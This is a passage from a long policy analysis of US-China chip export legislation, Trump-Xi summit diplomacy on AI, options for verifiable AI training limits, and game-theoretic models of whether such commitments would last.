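Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the bill. He told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war, so he will have to sign "almost anything" in it. That is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within days. The votes for the 2026 bill also exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but some Republicans who voted for it might not vote to override their own president.

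The bigger danger for supporters was that leaders would remove the measures before the vote, as they had in 2025. This time the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include them, which they never did for the GAIN AI Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more say over chips. Supporters in Congress could try again in January, when Democrats were due to take control of Congress.

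### Democrats and divided Republicans

Senate Democratic leader Schumer said in September that Trump was "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". The White House answered that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow overseas, and called its own controls the most rigorous in modern history. Biden's officials allowed the H20 but did not offer it to Beijing in exchange for magnets. Schumer's claim about the bargaining is better supported than his other claim, that Trump was handing China the technology to win the AI race. When he spoke, Chinese companies had received few H200s, mainly because Beijing was keeping the chips out.

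Warren objected to who was deciding the policy, a criticism that applies to Trump whether or not China took the chips. She wanted Congress to set the policy by law, and said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during Xi's visit. At the December hearing, she said the main questions included why the government had let Huang put national security at risk.

Republicans in Congress disagreed with the White House more than with each other. Mast, Banks, Cotton and Ricketts all led bills to limit the sales. In January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's authority. In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers criticised the bill in very similar words. Two of them made the same typing error, writing "Al" with a lowercase L instead of "AI".

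Khawam cites research linking several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before. Nobody has shown whether anyone paid for this campaign, or who. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The campaign had little visible effect, since only two members of the committee voted no.

### The opponents' case

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that foreign customers would trust American products less if they thought Washington controlled them. There is some evidence for this from China, whose internet regulator had cited calls for tracking features when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. Customers in other countries, such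 as Brazil or Indonesia, might also worry about American control.

Nvidia weakened this argument on 30 November 2026, when it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and the software can track chips for American government audits. Nvidia evidently thought these customers would accept some tracking, although it was under heavy political pressure at the time. A legal requirement could still cause more distrust than a company's own terms of sale.

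At the December hearing, Banks also questioned Huang's position on the GAIN AI Act. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The Dutch government also opposed the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. American industry warned that dictating whom an allied company can sell to would damage relations with the allies whose help the controls need. The concern is reasonable, but waiting for allies to agree voluntarily gives China time to buy equipment and make its own chips with it.

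Anthropic was the exception among major AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions on the bills both match their commercial interests, though that does not make either argument wrong. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips, and Nvidia profits from selling them.

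Some critics said the AI OVERWATCH Act would intrude on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. This is the weakest objection, because the president's authority over chip exports comes from Congress, which has taken back such authority before. In the defence bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter ones, after concerns about technology reaching China.

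Khawam, who takes oversight of chip sales seriously, has a better argument against a complete ban. He argues that a ban can outlast the reasons for it through inertia, and that it stops a president from responding to new circumstances. He would prefer that Congress review sales of the strongest chips too. The 18-month limit answers part of his objection, because the ban would end unless Congress acted again.

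### What a president could no longer offer

If Xi offered in Miami to guarantee rare-earth supplies for three years in return for Blackwell chips, Trump could accept under the law as it stood in early December and tell BIS to issue the licences. With the ban in force, he would need Congress to change the law first. He could still offer H200s, tariff cuts, approvals for renting chips abroad or another suspension of the affiliates rule.

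A ban on Blackwell sales to China would take away some of Trump's bargaining power. The loss is hard to measure, because he has never publicly offered Blackwell to Beijing and his officials persuaded him not to raise it in Busan. But Beijing may value the possibility that he will change his mind, and a future offer might win something that soybeans and tariffs could not. A ban would rule out such an offer even if China were willing to concede a great deal in return.

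In return, an American refusal would be much more credible. After Washington relaxed three controls in 2025, Beijing could reasonably conclude that enough pressure over rare earths would get another one relaxed. If Trump had no power to license Blackwell chips, it would be pointless for Beijing to withhold magnets to get them, and he could truthfully tell Xi that the decision was not his.

Beijing might then press Trump harder to relax the controls he could still change. The November rule on remote access would be an obvious target unless Congress also wrote it into law. The ban would protect the strongest chips but leave much of the bargaining over weaker chips and rented computing power unchanged.

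The same law would make some American offers less believable. Trump could promise Xi a steady supply of H200s, but each licence would need certifications and a 30-day wait, during which Congress could try to block the licence. If the final text cancels existing licences, Chinese companies would also lose permissions Trump had announced a year earlier.

If Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and the 18 months began then, the ban would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban would have lasted until a few weeks before his departure. The shorter ban would give him time to offer Blackwell to Xi before his term ends. By then Blackwell will probably be an older product, as the H200 was when he approved it. Nvidia would have good reason to lobby against an extension, and Beijing could decide to wait for the ban to expire.

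## Can deals between leaders produce limits on AI?

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 required either country to change how its companies build AI or how its armed forces use it. They might still agree to something stricter, but the odds depend on how strict it is, because persuading a rival to share bad news is much easier than persuading it to stop building a technology it hopes to win with.

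### A scale of AI limits

This table runs from the AI limit that would cost a government least to the one that would cost it most.

| AI limit | What each government would sacrifice | How the other could check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy about its failures | By spotting incidents that nobody reported | Agreed in September, no sign yet that it works |
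| Rule on military use | Some speed in war | Barely at all | An understanding, according to Bessent, with no published text |
| Shared safeguards against misuse | Some freedom to release models quickly | By testing released models | A subject for talks |
| Verified cap on training | Larger models | By counting chips and inspecting data centres | Nothing |
| Halt on superintelligence | Any chance of getting there first | As for a cap, and by watching research | Nothing |

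A training cap would limit how many computing operations a developer may use to build one model. An H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its top 8-bit speed does about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If the cap were an illustrative 10²⁷ operations, a developer would need 100,000 H200s running for 146 days to reach it, and a project that size is hard to hide.

A halt on superintelligence, as researchers define it, would be harder to police. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a laboratory could stay under a chip cap and still build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to know what the laboratory was working on as well as how many chips it had.

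A rule on military use would restrict countries less than a training cap, but it would be harder to verify. An inspector can count chips but cannot easily see whether an officer really made a decision.

The results of 2026 all require little of either government. This roughly matches the forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026), which two days before the Washington summit called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but identified an opening for narrower cooperation. Some American developers want more. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

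### The case for a window

In April 2025, at the height of the tariff war, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argued that Trump's transactional style might help produce limits on AI. Earlier presidents had quarrelled with Beijing over human rights and the international order. Brundage and Werner thought a president who cared less about those subjects could bargain over a single shared danger.

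Trump has been willing to drop positions that his party held. He approved H200 sales to China against the wishes of many Republicans in Congress. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* describes him promoting closer ties in May after a decade of decoupling that he had done more than any other president to start. A conservative president also has some protection from attacks by the right. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary recalled Richard Nixon's meeting with Mao and urged a deal with Xi, including a safety pledge on self-improving AI research.

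Brundage and Werner cited Trump's remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he worried about losing control of it. By September 2026 he was calling such warnings a "sick conspiracy", which weakens the pair's evidence about his views. He could change his mind again, but his changes of mind are as likely to undo an AI limit as to produce one.

Trump can also overrule his officials. According to Axios, in the weeks before the Beijing summit the State Department sanctioned three Chinese satellite-imagery firms, the Treasury sanctioned several refineries, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale". Trump went to Beijing anyway and agreed to open AI talks. But in Busan, his advisers had talked him out of raising Blackwell chips. He has overruled officials for a chip sale and for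 a summit, but he is not known to have done so for a limit on AI.

Frequent meetings create deadlines. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper with low expectations for the summit, acknowledges that such meetings give departments a strong incentive to finish their work. Bessent, for example, announced his proposal for an incident channel on a Sunday, and the White House announced the agreement that Friday. But short deadlines favour agreements that officials can finish in days, and a verified training cap would require technical work on inspection that nobody has publicly begun.

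Xi's position may be the best argument for seeking limits through a deal between leaders. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for keeping AI "always under human control", according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). *Xi-Trump September Summit* (Gupta, 2026) listed "a splash on AI safety" among the things Xi would need from Washington to call the visit a success. If so, Trump had a partner who wanted a visible result and might not have asked for much in return.

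Xi has never said what human control would require. Xiao, deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concedes that China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the talks. Washington could find out how serious Xi is by proposing something specific, such as common tests for dangerous abilities before AI models are released, but it has not publicly done so.

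Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy, proposed a modest version of the deal in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). Under his "competition floor", the two countries would cooperate against the risks of AI weapons in the wrong hands and AI that escapes control, but compete without restraint on chips, models and markets. He asked only that the May summit produce one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and one official on each side with the power to follow it up. By late September, four months later, the governments had published similar sentences in separate lists but had named no officials.

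### What leaders can settle in person

In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), the political scientist Marcus Holmes draws on neuroscience to argue that people read each other's intentions much better in person than through letters or intermediaries. By his account, two leaders who meet can come to trust each other even when their countries' weapons give them reason for suspicion.

Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo are more cautious in *The Personal Touch* (2012). They show that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions to judge whether a counterpart is sincere, but those impressions can be wrong. Neville Chamberlain, one of their cases, met Hitler in 1938 and came away believing he would keep his word.

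Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, where Trump praised their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If Holmes is right, such meetings could help each man judge whether the other means to use AI against him. That would help an incident channel, because a warning is useless if the recipient thinks it is a trick. It would help much less with a training cap, because Xi could be sincere and still not know what a laboratory in Hangzhou was training.

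The Cold War provides a precedent for leaders going far beyond what their officials had prepared. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close in two days to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine his missile-defence programme to the laboratory. The following year, the two men signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

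The Reykjavik summit supports the optimists on what two leaders can do together. It also shows that they are likely to fail over a technology that one of them regards as his country's great advantage. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News.

### Does Trump object to limits, or only to losing?

Trump has repeatedly rejected binding rules on AI. In September he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has done harm, so this is close to having no AI rules. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the administration calls attempts at international governance "anti-American" in its AI Action Plan.

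A president can reject global rules on AI and still want bilateral rules on its dangers to cybersecurity and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration abandoned much of the earlier work on AI governance but kept a narrower interest in these two areas. It did so because failures there could be catastrophic and damage national security.

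Trump has said he opposes limits because Chinese companies would catch up. That is an objection to limiting only one side, so it also leaves room for a deal that caps both countries and lets each check the other's compliance.

But Trump and his officials also talk about winning, and a cap would stop anyone from winning. The magazine article *MAD problem* reports that Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." If the administration believes this, it will not accept a shared cap, even with good inspections. Its behaviour so far fits the wish to win better than the fear of falling behind. Xi called for human control in both September and November, and Trump made no public offer of reciprocal limits beyond a "minimum" he did not define.

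Military use is the one area where Trump may have gone further than experts expected. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao wrote that Trump's efforts to present himself as a peace president created an opportunity to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Sun suggested including other strategic weapons and going through nuclear decision-making step by step to agree where AI should have no part. If Bessent described the Shenzhen conversation accurately, the leaders covered far more weapons than Sun had proposed, but did not work out any of the details an officer would need to know what to do.

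### Soybeans, pandas and missing experts

The leaders also have to divide their time between AI and other issues. Gupta listed the truce, the two trade and investment boards, Taiwan, Iran, Russia and the Korean Peninsula among the things Xi needed in September. The American results included coal and, according to ChinaTechNews, two pandas for a US zoo.

Optimists can answer that a crowded agenda gives negotiators more to trade. A government that badly wanted an AI limit could offer tariff concessions in return. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) also reports that analysts thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the truce extension.

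So far, neither government has publicly offered to give up anything on trade in exchange for an AI limit. The political incentives favor putting trade first. American farmers vote, and they know within a season if China has not bought their soybeans, but hardly any voter would notice if the two governments failed to agree on how to test an AI model.

A leader's promise also needs somebody to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, an endorsement from the top "produces a channel rather than a process". The American government's main model-testing experts work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power over model releases. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.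 In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

Trump could fix much of this with an order, so it is a weaker objection than his dislike of rules. The report expresses hope that the dialogue will push both governments to build what they lack. It predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and lead to technical exchanges and small confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

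Shared safeguards against misuse look like the strictest achievable limit. Since 2024, the US nuclear-weapons agency has been testing whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that this kind of misuse could be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread. Xiao would also start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and proposes lists of protected infrastructure and of cyber activities that both countries would treat as unacceptable.

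Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposes that the United States and China compare their methods of testing AI models for extreme risks. Each side could explain how it organises the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but withhold the prompts that work and any sensitive biological data. Singer is optimistic because a laboratory in Shanghai has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's.

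Harding warns American officials to remain sceptical of any guardrail they cannot enforce or verify. This is a serious problem for the military understanding, but less so for tests of finished models, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models and American officials can download and examine them. However, officials could do this only after release, when criminals can download the models too.

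### Could chips pay for restraint?

The United States might try to get a stricter limit on AI by offering to ease its chip export controls if Beijing promises stronger safety measures. Singer calls this trade "chips for safety." At the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. Singer says Washington was right to reject such a deal then and should reject it again.

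There is no public evidence that anyone has exchanged a chip concession for AI restraint. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed controls in return for rare earths and charged companies for permission to sell chips. In 2026 negotiators kept chip controls out of their talks on the incident channel, so the United States made no chip concessions for that year's modest AI results. Heritage's warning against trading away security therefore applies to a bargain that nobody has yet made. But as long as Beijing can get controls relaxed by supplying rare-earth magnets, it has little reason to offer AI restraint as well.

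China would probably ask for a lot. The Chinese advisers, laboratory directors and strategists Beall met all complained, in the same order, about export controls, restrictions on renting computing power abroad, and the blacklisting of companies. Xiao asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the talks. But Washington issued the remote-access rule three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, in the month when the AI dialogue was due.

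A training cap set at the same level for both countries would favor China. American developers would reach it first because they have far more chips, and Chinese developers could then catch up. China therefore may not need concessions to agree to it, and Washington could reasonably ask for some itself.

A different cap might fix each country's share of the world's computing power, but Chinese officials would hate this because it would keep China in second place. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made them wary of deals that might lock the country into a lower rank. Beall met the same distrust in Beijing when he mentioned how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

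Beijing would want a lot in return for a cap like that, but American chips would close the gap the cap was meant to preserve. Chips are therefore a poor trade for either kind of cap. It makes more sense to trade them for a smaller promise, such as sharing test results, but Harding's general warning against exchanging lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains fully applies there. Beijing could stop sharing results at any time and still have H200s that work for years after delivery.

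Selling chips before a deal also reduces Washington's leverage, because it cannot take back an H200 after delivery. It has lost little leverage this way so far because Beijing let in so few chips. But Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s also suggests that offering them in a deal would not have secured much restraint. Offering Blackwell chips might secure more, unless Congress bans their sale.

In *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Mallaby (2026) argues that the United States should work with Beijing on safety instead of fighting over chip controls. He thinks the race is already tied, partly because Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres. If he is right, the United States would lose little by giving up the controls, but Beijing would have no reason to offer much in return. The complaints Beall heard, however, suggest that the controls still hurt.

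### Would more chips make a cap harder to verify?

Inspectors can rule out a secret training run only if they can account for nearly every chip. Suppose a forbidden run needs 100,000 H200-equivalents, as in the example above. The inspectors then have to account for all but 100,000:

share to account for = (total chips − 100,000) ÷ total chips

CNAS put China's own AI chip output for 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents. If those were the only chips in the country, inspectors would have to find 74 per cent of them. If China also imported 850,000 H200s, the full allowance under the January rule, inspectors would have to find 92 per cent of the total. China's older and smuggled chips would raise both percentages.

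The calculation treats all chips as equally hard to find, but licensed imports are easier to track. Nvidia and the US government know how many licensed H200s each buyer received, while the government can only estimate how many chips Huawei makes. A cap would be easier to check if American chips replaced Chinese ones, but Huawei was selling everything it could produce, so imports would mostly have added to Huawei's chips rather than replaced them.

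Brundage and Werner expected that the two countries would have to verify their commitments by tracking computing power. They pointed to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI equivalent, each country might invite the other to monitor one training run in one data centre. Neither would have to accept a cap first, and both would learn whether the methods worked.

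In exchange for any limit on training, the United States would do better to offer China rented computing power than chips. A chip in Malaysia, for example, stays outside China, its operator can keep records of how customers use it, and Washington can end the arrangement by refusing the next licence. The November rule already allows officials to approve large rentals case by case, so they could require a monitored limit on training as a condition of approval. Chinese companies might refuse to let a foreign operator watch their work, and Beijing would dislike the dependence. But access to foreign data centres was second on Beall's list of complaints, so the offer would have some value to China.

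Washington has something else to offer in exchange for safeguards against misuse, because Beijing fears American models such as Mythos. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo suggested considering whether China could come under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. For example, the United States could give Chinese banks and hospitals early warning of software flaws that American models had found, in exchange for common testing standards. These warnings would not help China train a better model. But American intelligence agencies would lose some flaws that they might have wanted to exploit, and would probably be the first to object.

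## Can such commitments last?

An AI limit would have to hold for years, including under later leaders who never agreed to it. Trump and Xi have not yet agreed to a binding limit, so the best evidence of whether one would last is how long their commitments on trade and chips have held.

### The record since April 2025

The table includes restrictions that a government had announced as settled policy, because the other side and many companies planned around them.

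| Commitment | Made | Changed | Who changed it and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: indefinite ban on H20 sales | 9 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | The US lifted it after lobbying by Nvidia and, according to Lutnick, in return for magnets |
| Both: Geneva tariff deal | May 2025 | May 2025 | The US added export curbs, accusing China of delaying magnets |
| Both: London framework on rare earths | June 2025 | 9 October 2025 | China imposed wider rare-earth controls after the US affiliates rule |
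| US: 15 per cent revenue share | August 2025 | 8 December 2025 | The US moved to a 25 per cent charge, which it later gave a clearer legal basis |
| US: affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | The US agreed to suspend it to get relief on rare earths |
| China: new rare-earth controls | 9 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | China agreed to suspend them in exchange |
| Both: trade truce | 30 October 2025 | 23 September 2026 | Both extended it by two months to keep negotiating |
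| Both: pledge to avoid major escalation | 30 October 2025 | 19 November 2026 (disputed) | The US restricted remote access during the Nvidia scandal |
| China: suspension of its ban on selling gallium and similar materials to the US | November 2025 | 24 November 2026 | China extended it by two months, which a Chinese researcher called goodwill |
| US: permission to sell the H200 | 8 December 2025 | Still in force | Beijing kept most of the chips out, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
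| Both: AI talks in November 2026 | September 2026 | No session confirmed by early December | Neither government has explained |

All six commitments made before the Busan meeting changed within about four months. The Geneva and London deals both broke down over export controls. The truce agreed at Busan has lasted much longer, and was 13 months old in early December 2026.

The pledge to avoid major escalation is the hardest to judge. Paul Triolo described it in the DigiChina forum as a promise that neither side would take steps the other viewed as major escalations, especially on semiconductors and rare earths. The published Busan terms contain nothing so broad. China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the remote-access rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).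 Outsiders cannot check this claim because nobody has published the consensus's wording.

Even the extensions were less firm than they sounded. Bessent announced the longer truce on 23 September, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect only on 9 November, the day the old suspension was due to end. For nearly seven weeks, American exporters had to rely on Bessent's word. China's suspensions were also conditional. Its exporters still need a licence to send goods with military uses to the 16 American organisations it blacklisted in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

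A promise is easier to track when it includes a number. Bessent said in September that China was on course to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on a separate pledge to buy other farm products (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The AI promises include no such figures.

### Why a government might keep its word

A government's commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to expect the government to keep it when breaking it becomes tempting. No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so that reason has to come from somewhere else.

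Voters might help such commitments last. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down in public suffers politically at home, and this harm, called an audience cost, grows as the confrontation continues. Leaders therefore have less reason to bluff, and each side can learn whether the other is serious. Democratic leaders should be easier to believe because voters can remove them.

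The evidence for this theory is mixed. Audience costs seem to have decided few crises since 1945, and voters often care more about what a leader does than about whether he is consistent. Autocrats can also face punishment from their own elites. Trump's chip policy gives sceptics some support. He banned the H20 indefinitely and allowed it again three months later, and there is no sign that his voters minded. Breaking a limit on AI would probably do him even less harm with voters, and some would approve if they thought China was catching up.

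Even a leader who wants to keep a promise may be unable to. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes leaders as playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. An agreement has to be acceptable at both. Putnam calls the deals that a country's domestic players would accept its "win-set". If that set is small, the two sides are less likely to agree, and a leader is more likely to fail to deliver what he signed, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing imports, but Congress did not approve the change.

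Authoritarian governments also have to negotiate with domestic groups over international agreements. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. A rule on military AI would similarly need the cooperation of China's armed forces, whatever Xi had told Trump.

The remote-access rule could be either a deliberate defection or one Trump could not prevent. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, and Trump was warmly embracing Xi within days, so Beijing could blame hawkish officials. But those officials work for Trump, who could have stopped them. Putnam warns that a negotiator may try to pass off a deliberate defection as an involuntary one. Congress could soon provide a clearer case of involuntary defection. Lawmakers were moving closer to a deal to ban Chinese cars in November, China Money Network reported, and Trump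 might find that hard to block.

Putnam also gives an encouraging example, the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did. He could have done nothing in return, but he kept his promise because breaking it would have damaged him at home and abroad.

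### When the promise belongs to a leader

Governments sometimes punish a leader instead of a country. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), cite the Gulf states, which cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. After he died in 1999, they quickly offered the new king money and trade, although his policies were much the same.

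In McGillivray and Smith's model, other countries refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated them but give his successor a fresh start. Citizens therefore have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and leaders who want to stay in office keep their agreements. This works only if both countries can replace their leaders fairly easily. If either cannot, they find that cooperation is no easier than when countries punish each other as a whole instead of targeting individual leaders.

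This mechanism is almost no help to Trump and Xi, because Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out and Trump cannot be elected to a third term whether he keeps his promises or not. The theory offers more hope for repairing a collapsed deal, because a new president would not be blamed for Trump's breach. But it assumes that the new leader wants the same things as the old one, and a new American president may not.

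### A worked example

The usual model for such problems is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3, called R for reward. If both break the limit, each gets 1, called P for punishment. If only one complies, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, called T for temptation.

In any single year, a country does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. But if one breach ends the deal for good, the cheater gains 2 that year, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 in every later year, by getting 1 instead of 3.

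How much those later years matter depends on two numbers. The first, δ, is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. The second, q, is the chance each year that the deal collapses for unrelated reasons, such as a tariff war or a crisis over Taiwan. Both countries comply if

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

To see where this comes from, count only what a country gets above the 1 a year it would have after a collapse. Complying is worth 2 a year for as long as the deal survives, which adds up to 2 ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q)). Cheating is worth 4, once. With δ at 0.9, the results are:

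| Yearly chance of collapse (q) | δ(1 − q) | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 20.0 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 4 | No |

The limit stops holding when q passes about 0.44. Both governments may prefer having the limit and still break it, because each expects something else to end the deal soon and does not want to be the one that held back.

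A deal can also fail when both sides would rather keep it. At q = 0.2, neither government wants to cheat, but the deal has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five years.

Nobody knows the real value of q for the United States and China. The deal's survival in the 13 months since Busan is encouraging but weak evidence that it will last. A deal with a 50 per cent yearly risk of collapse would have a 47 per cent chance of lasting that long, and one with a 20 per cent risk would have a 79 per cent chance. The two failed deals of 2025 point to a higher risk.

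### Why AI is harder than tariffs

Importers find out almost at once when a government raises a tariff, but a forbidden training run might stay secret for years. If a country can cheat for k years before anyone notices, the condition becomes (δ(1 − q))ᵏ ≥ 0.5. At q = 0.2, a two-year delay gives 0.52, which is barely enough, while a three-year delay gives 0.37, which is too low for the limit to hold. Faster inspections can therefore make up for a good deal of political instability.

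The temptation may also be much larger than 5. Some officials talk as if the first country to build superintelligence will win for good. If T is 20, δ(1 − q) has to be at least about 0.89. With δ at 0.9, even a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse would be too high. The threat to end the deal might not deter a country that expected to win by cheating.

These payoffs are invented, and the model's strategy, known as a grim trigger, is harsher than real diplomacy, including that between Trump and Xi. McGillivray and Smith note that it works badly when countries can misread each other. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory by accident, the other country might mistake this for a deliberate breach, and the strategy would then end the deal permanently.

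### A truce that bends

The truce has survived several events that could have ended it. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, the administration started replacing them under another law, Section 301. Beijing accepted this because, according to Gupta, the two sides had agreed that the replacements on Chinese goods would not exceed 20 per cent. A 12.5 per cent tariff and a proposed 7.5 per cent tariff would together reach that limit. But China said in November that it would watch the new tariffs and might adjust its own, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

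In late April the Treasury sanctioned five Chinese refiners that handle Iranian oil. Beijing used its blocking rules for the first time, ordering its banks to disregard the sanctions. It then told the banks to hold back on new loans to those refiners, so they avoided a direct clash with Washington. When the United States later sanctioned more than 60 targets over Iran, it left out Chinese refiners and banks.

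The most serious test before November came on 5 August, when China responded to American bans on several Chinese technology products by blacklisting seven American companies and organisations and tightening export controls on drones. *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) called this China's widest package of measures since October 2025. The Commerce Ministry described the measures as "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). They did not change the suspended rare-earth controls, and seven weeks later the two governments extended the truce.

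The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November. China threatened countermeasures over remote access on the 17th, then on the 24th extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). This is good evidence that both governments want to keep the truce and can retaliate without ending it.

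The truce holds, however, because each side can damage the other. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that both are using the calm to reduce their dependence on each other before the next round. The United States is looking for other sources of processed rare earths, and China wants to do without American technology. This makes both countries safer but may weaken the truce, because a collapse would hurt less. In the game, this raises P. If P rises from 1 to 2, the condition tightens from 0.5 to 0.67, and the highest tolerable q falls from 44 to 26 per cent.

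An AI limit has no such threat behind it unless the governments link it to trade. Washington could threaten to restore tariffs if China broke a training cap, and China could threaten to withhold magnets. That would discourage cheating, but a quarrel over soybeans or port fees could then end the AI limit.

### Short terms, boards and treaties

A short agreement suits governments that distrust each other, since neither risks much by signing. Bessent said the two-month extension gave both sides "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". China said the extension created space for further talks (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). Gupta had expected the leaders to renew the truce for about a year, so either they trusted each other less than he thought or they saw more value in a deadline.

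A two-month training cap would be useless, because a large training run can take longer than that. A rolling term would work better. The two governments could agree on a two-year cap and extend it by a year every year, so that companies and inspectors always had at least a year's certainty. But negotiators bargain harder over longer agreements, because the conditions will bind their governments for longer.

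The new Boards of Trade and Investment may help the commitments last. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the boards might stop either side from arbitrarily destroying the truce, even if they did not create trust. They give officials regular meetings and a reason to warn each other before acting, but they did not stop Washington from issuing the remote-access rule.

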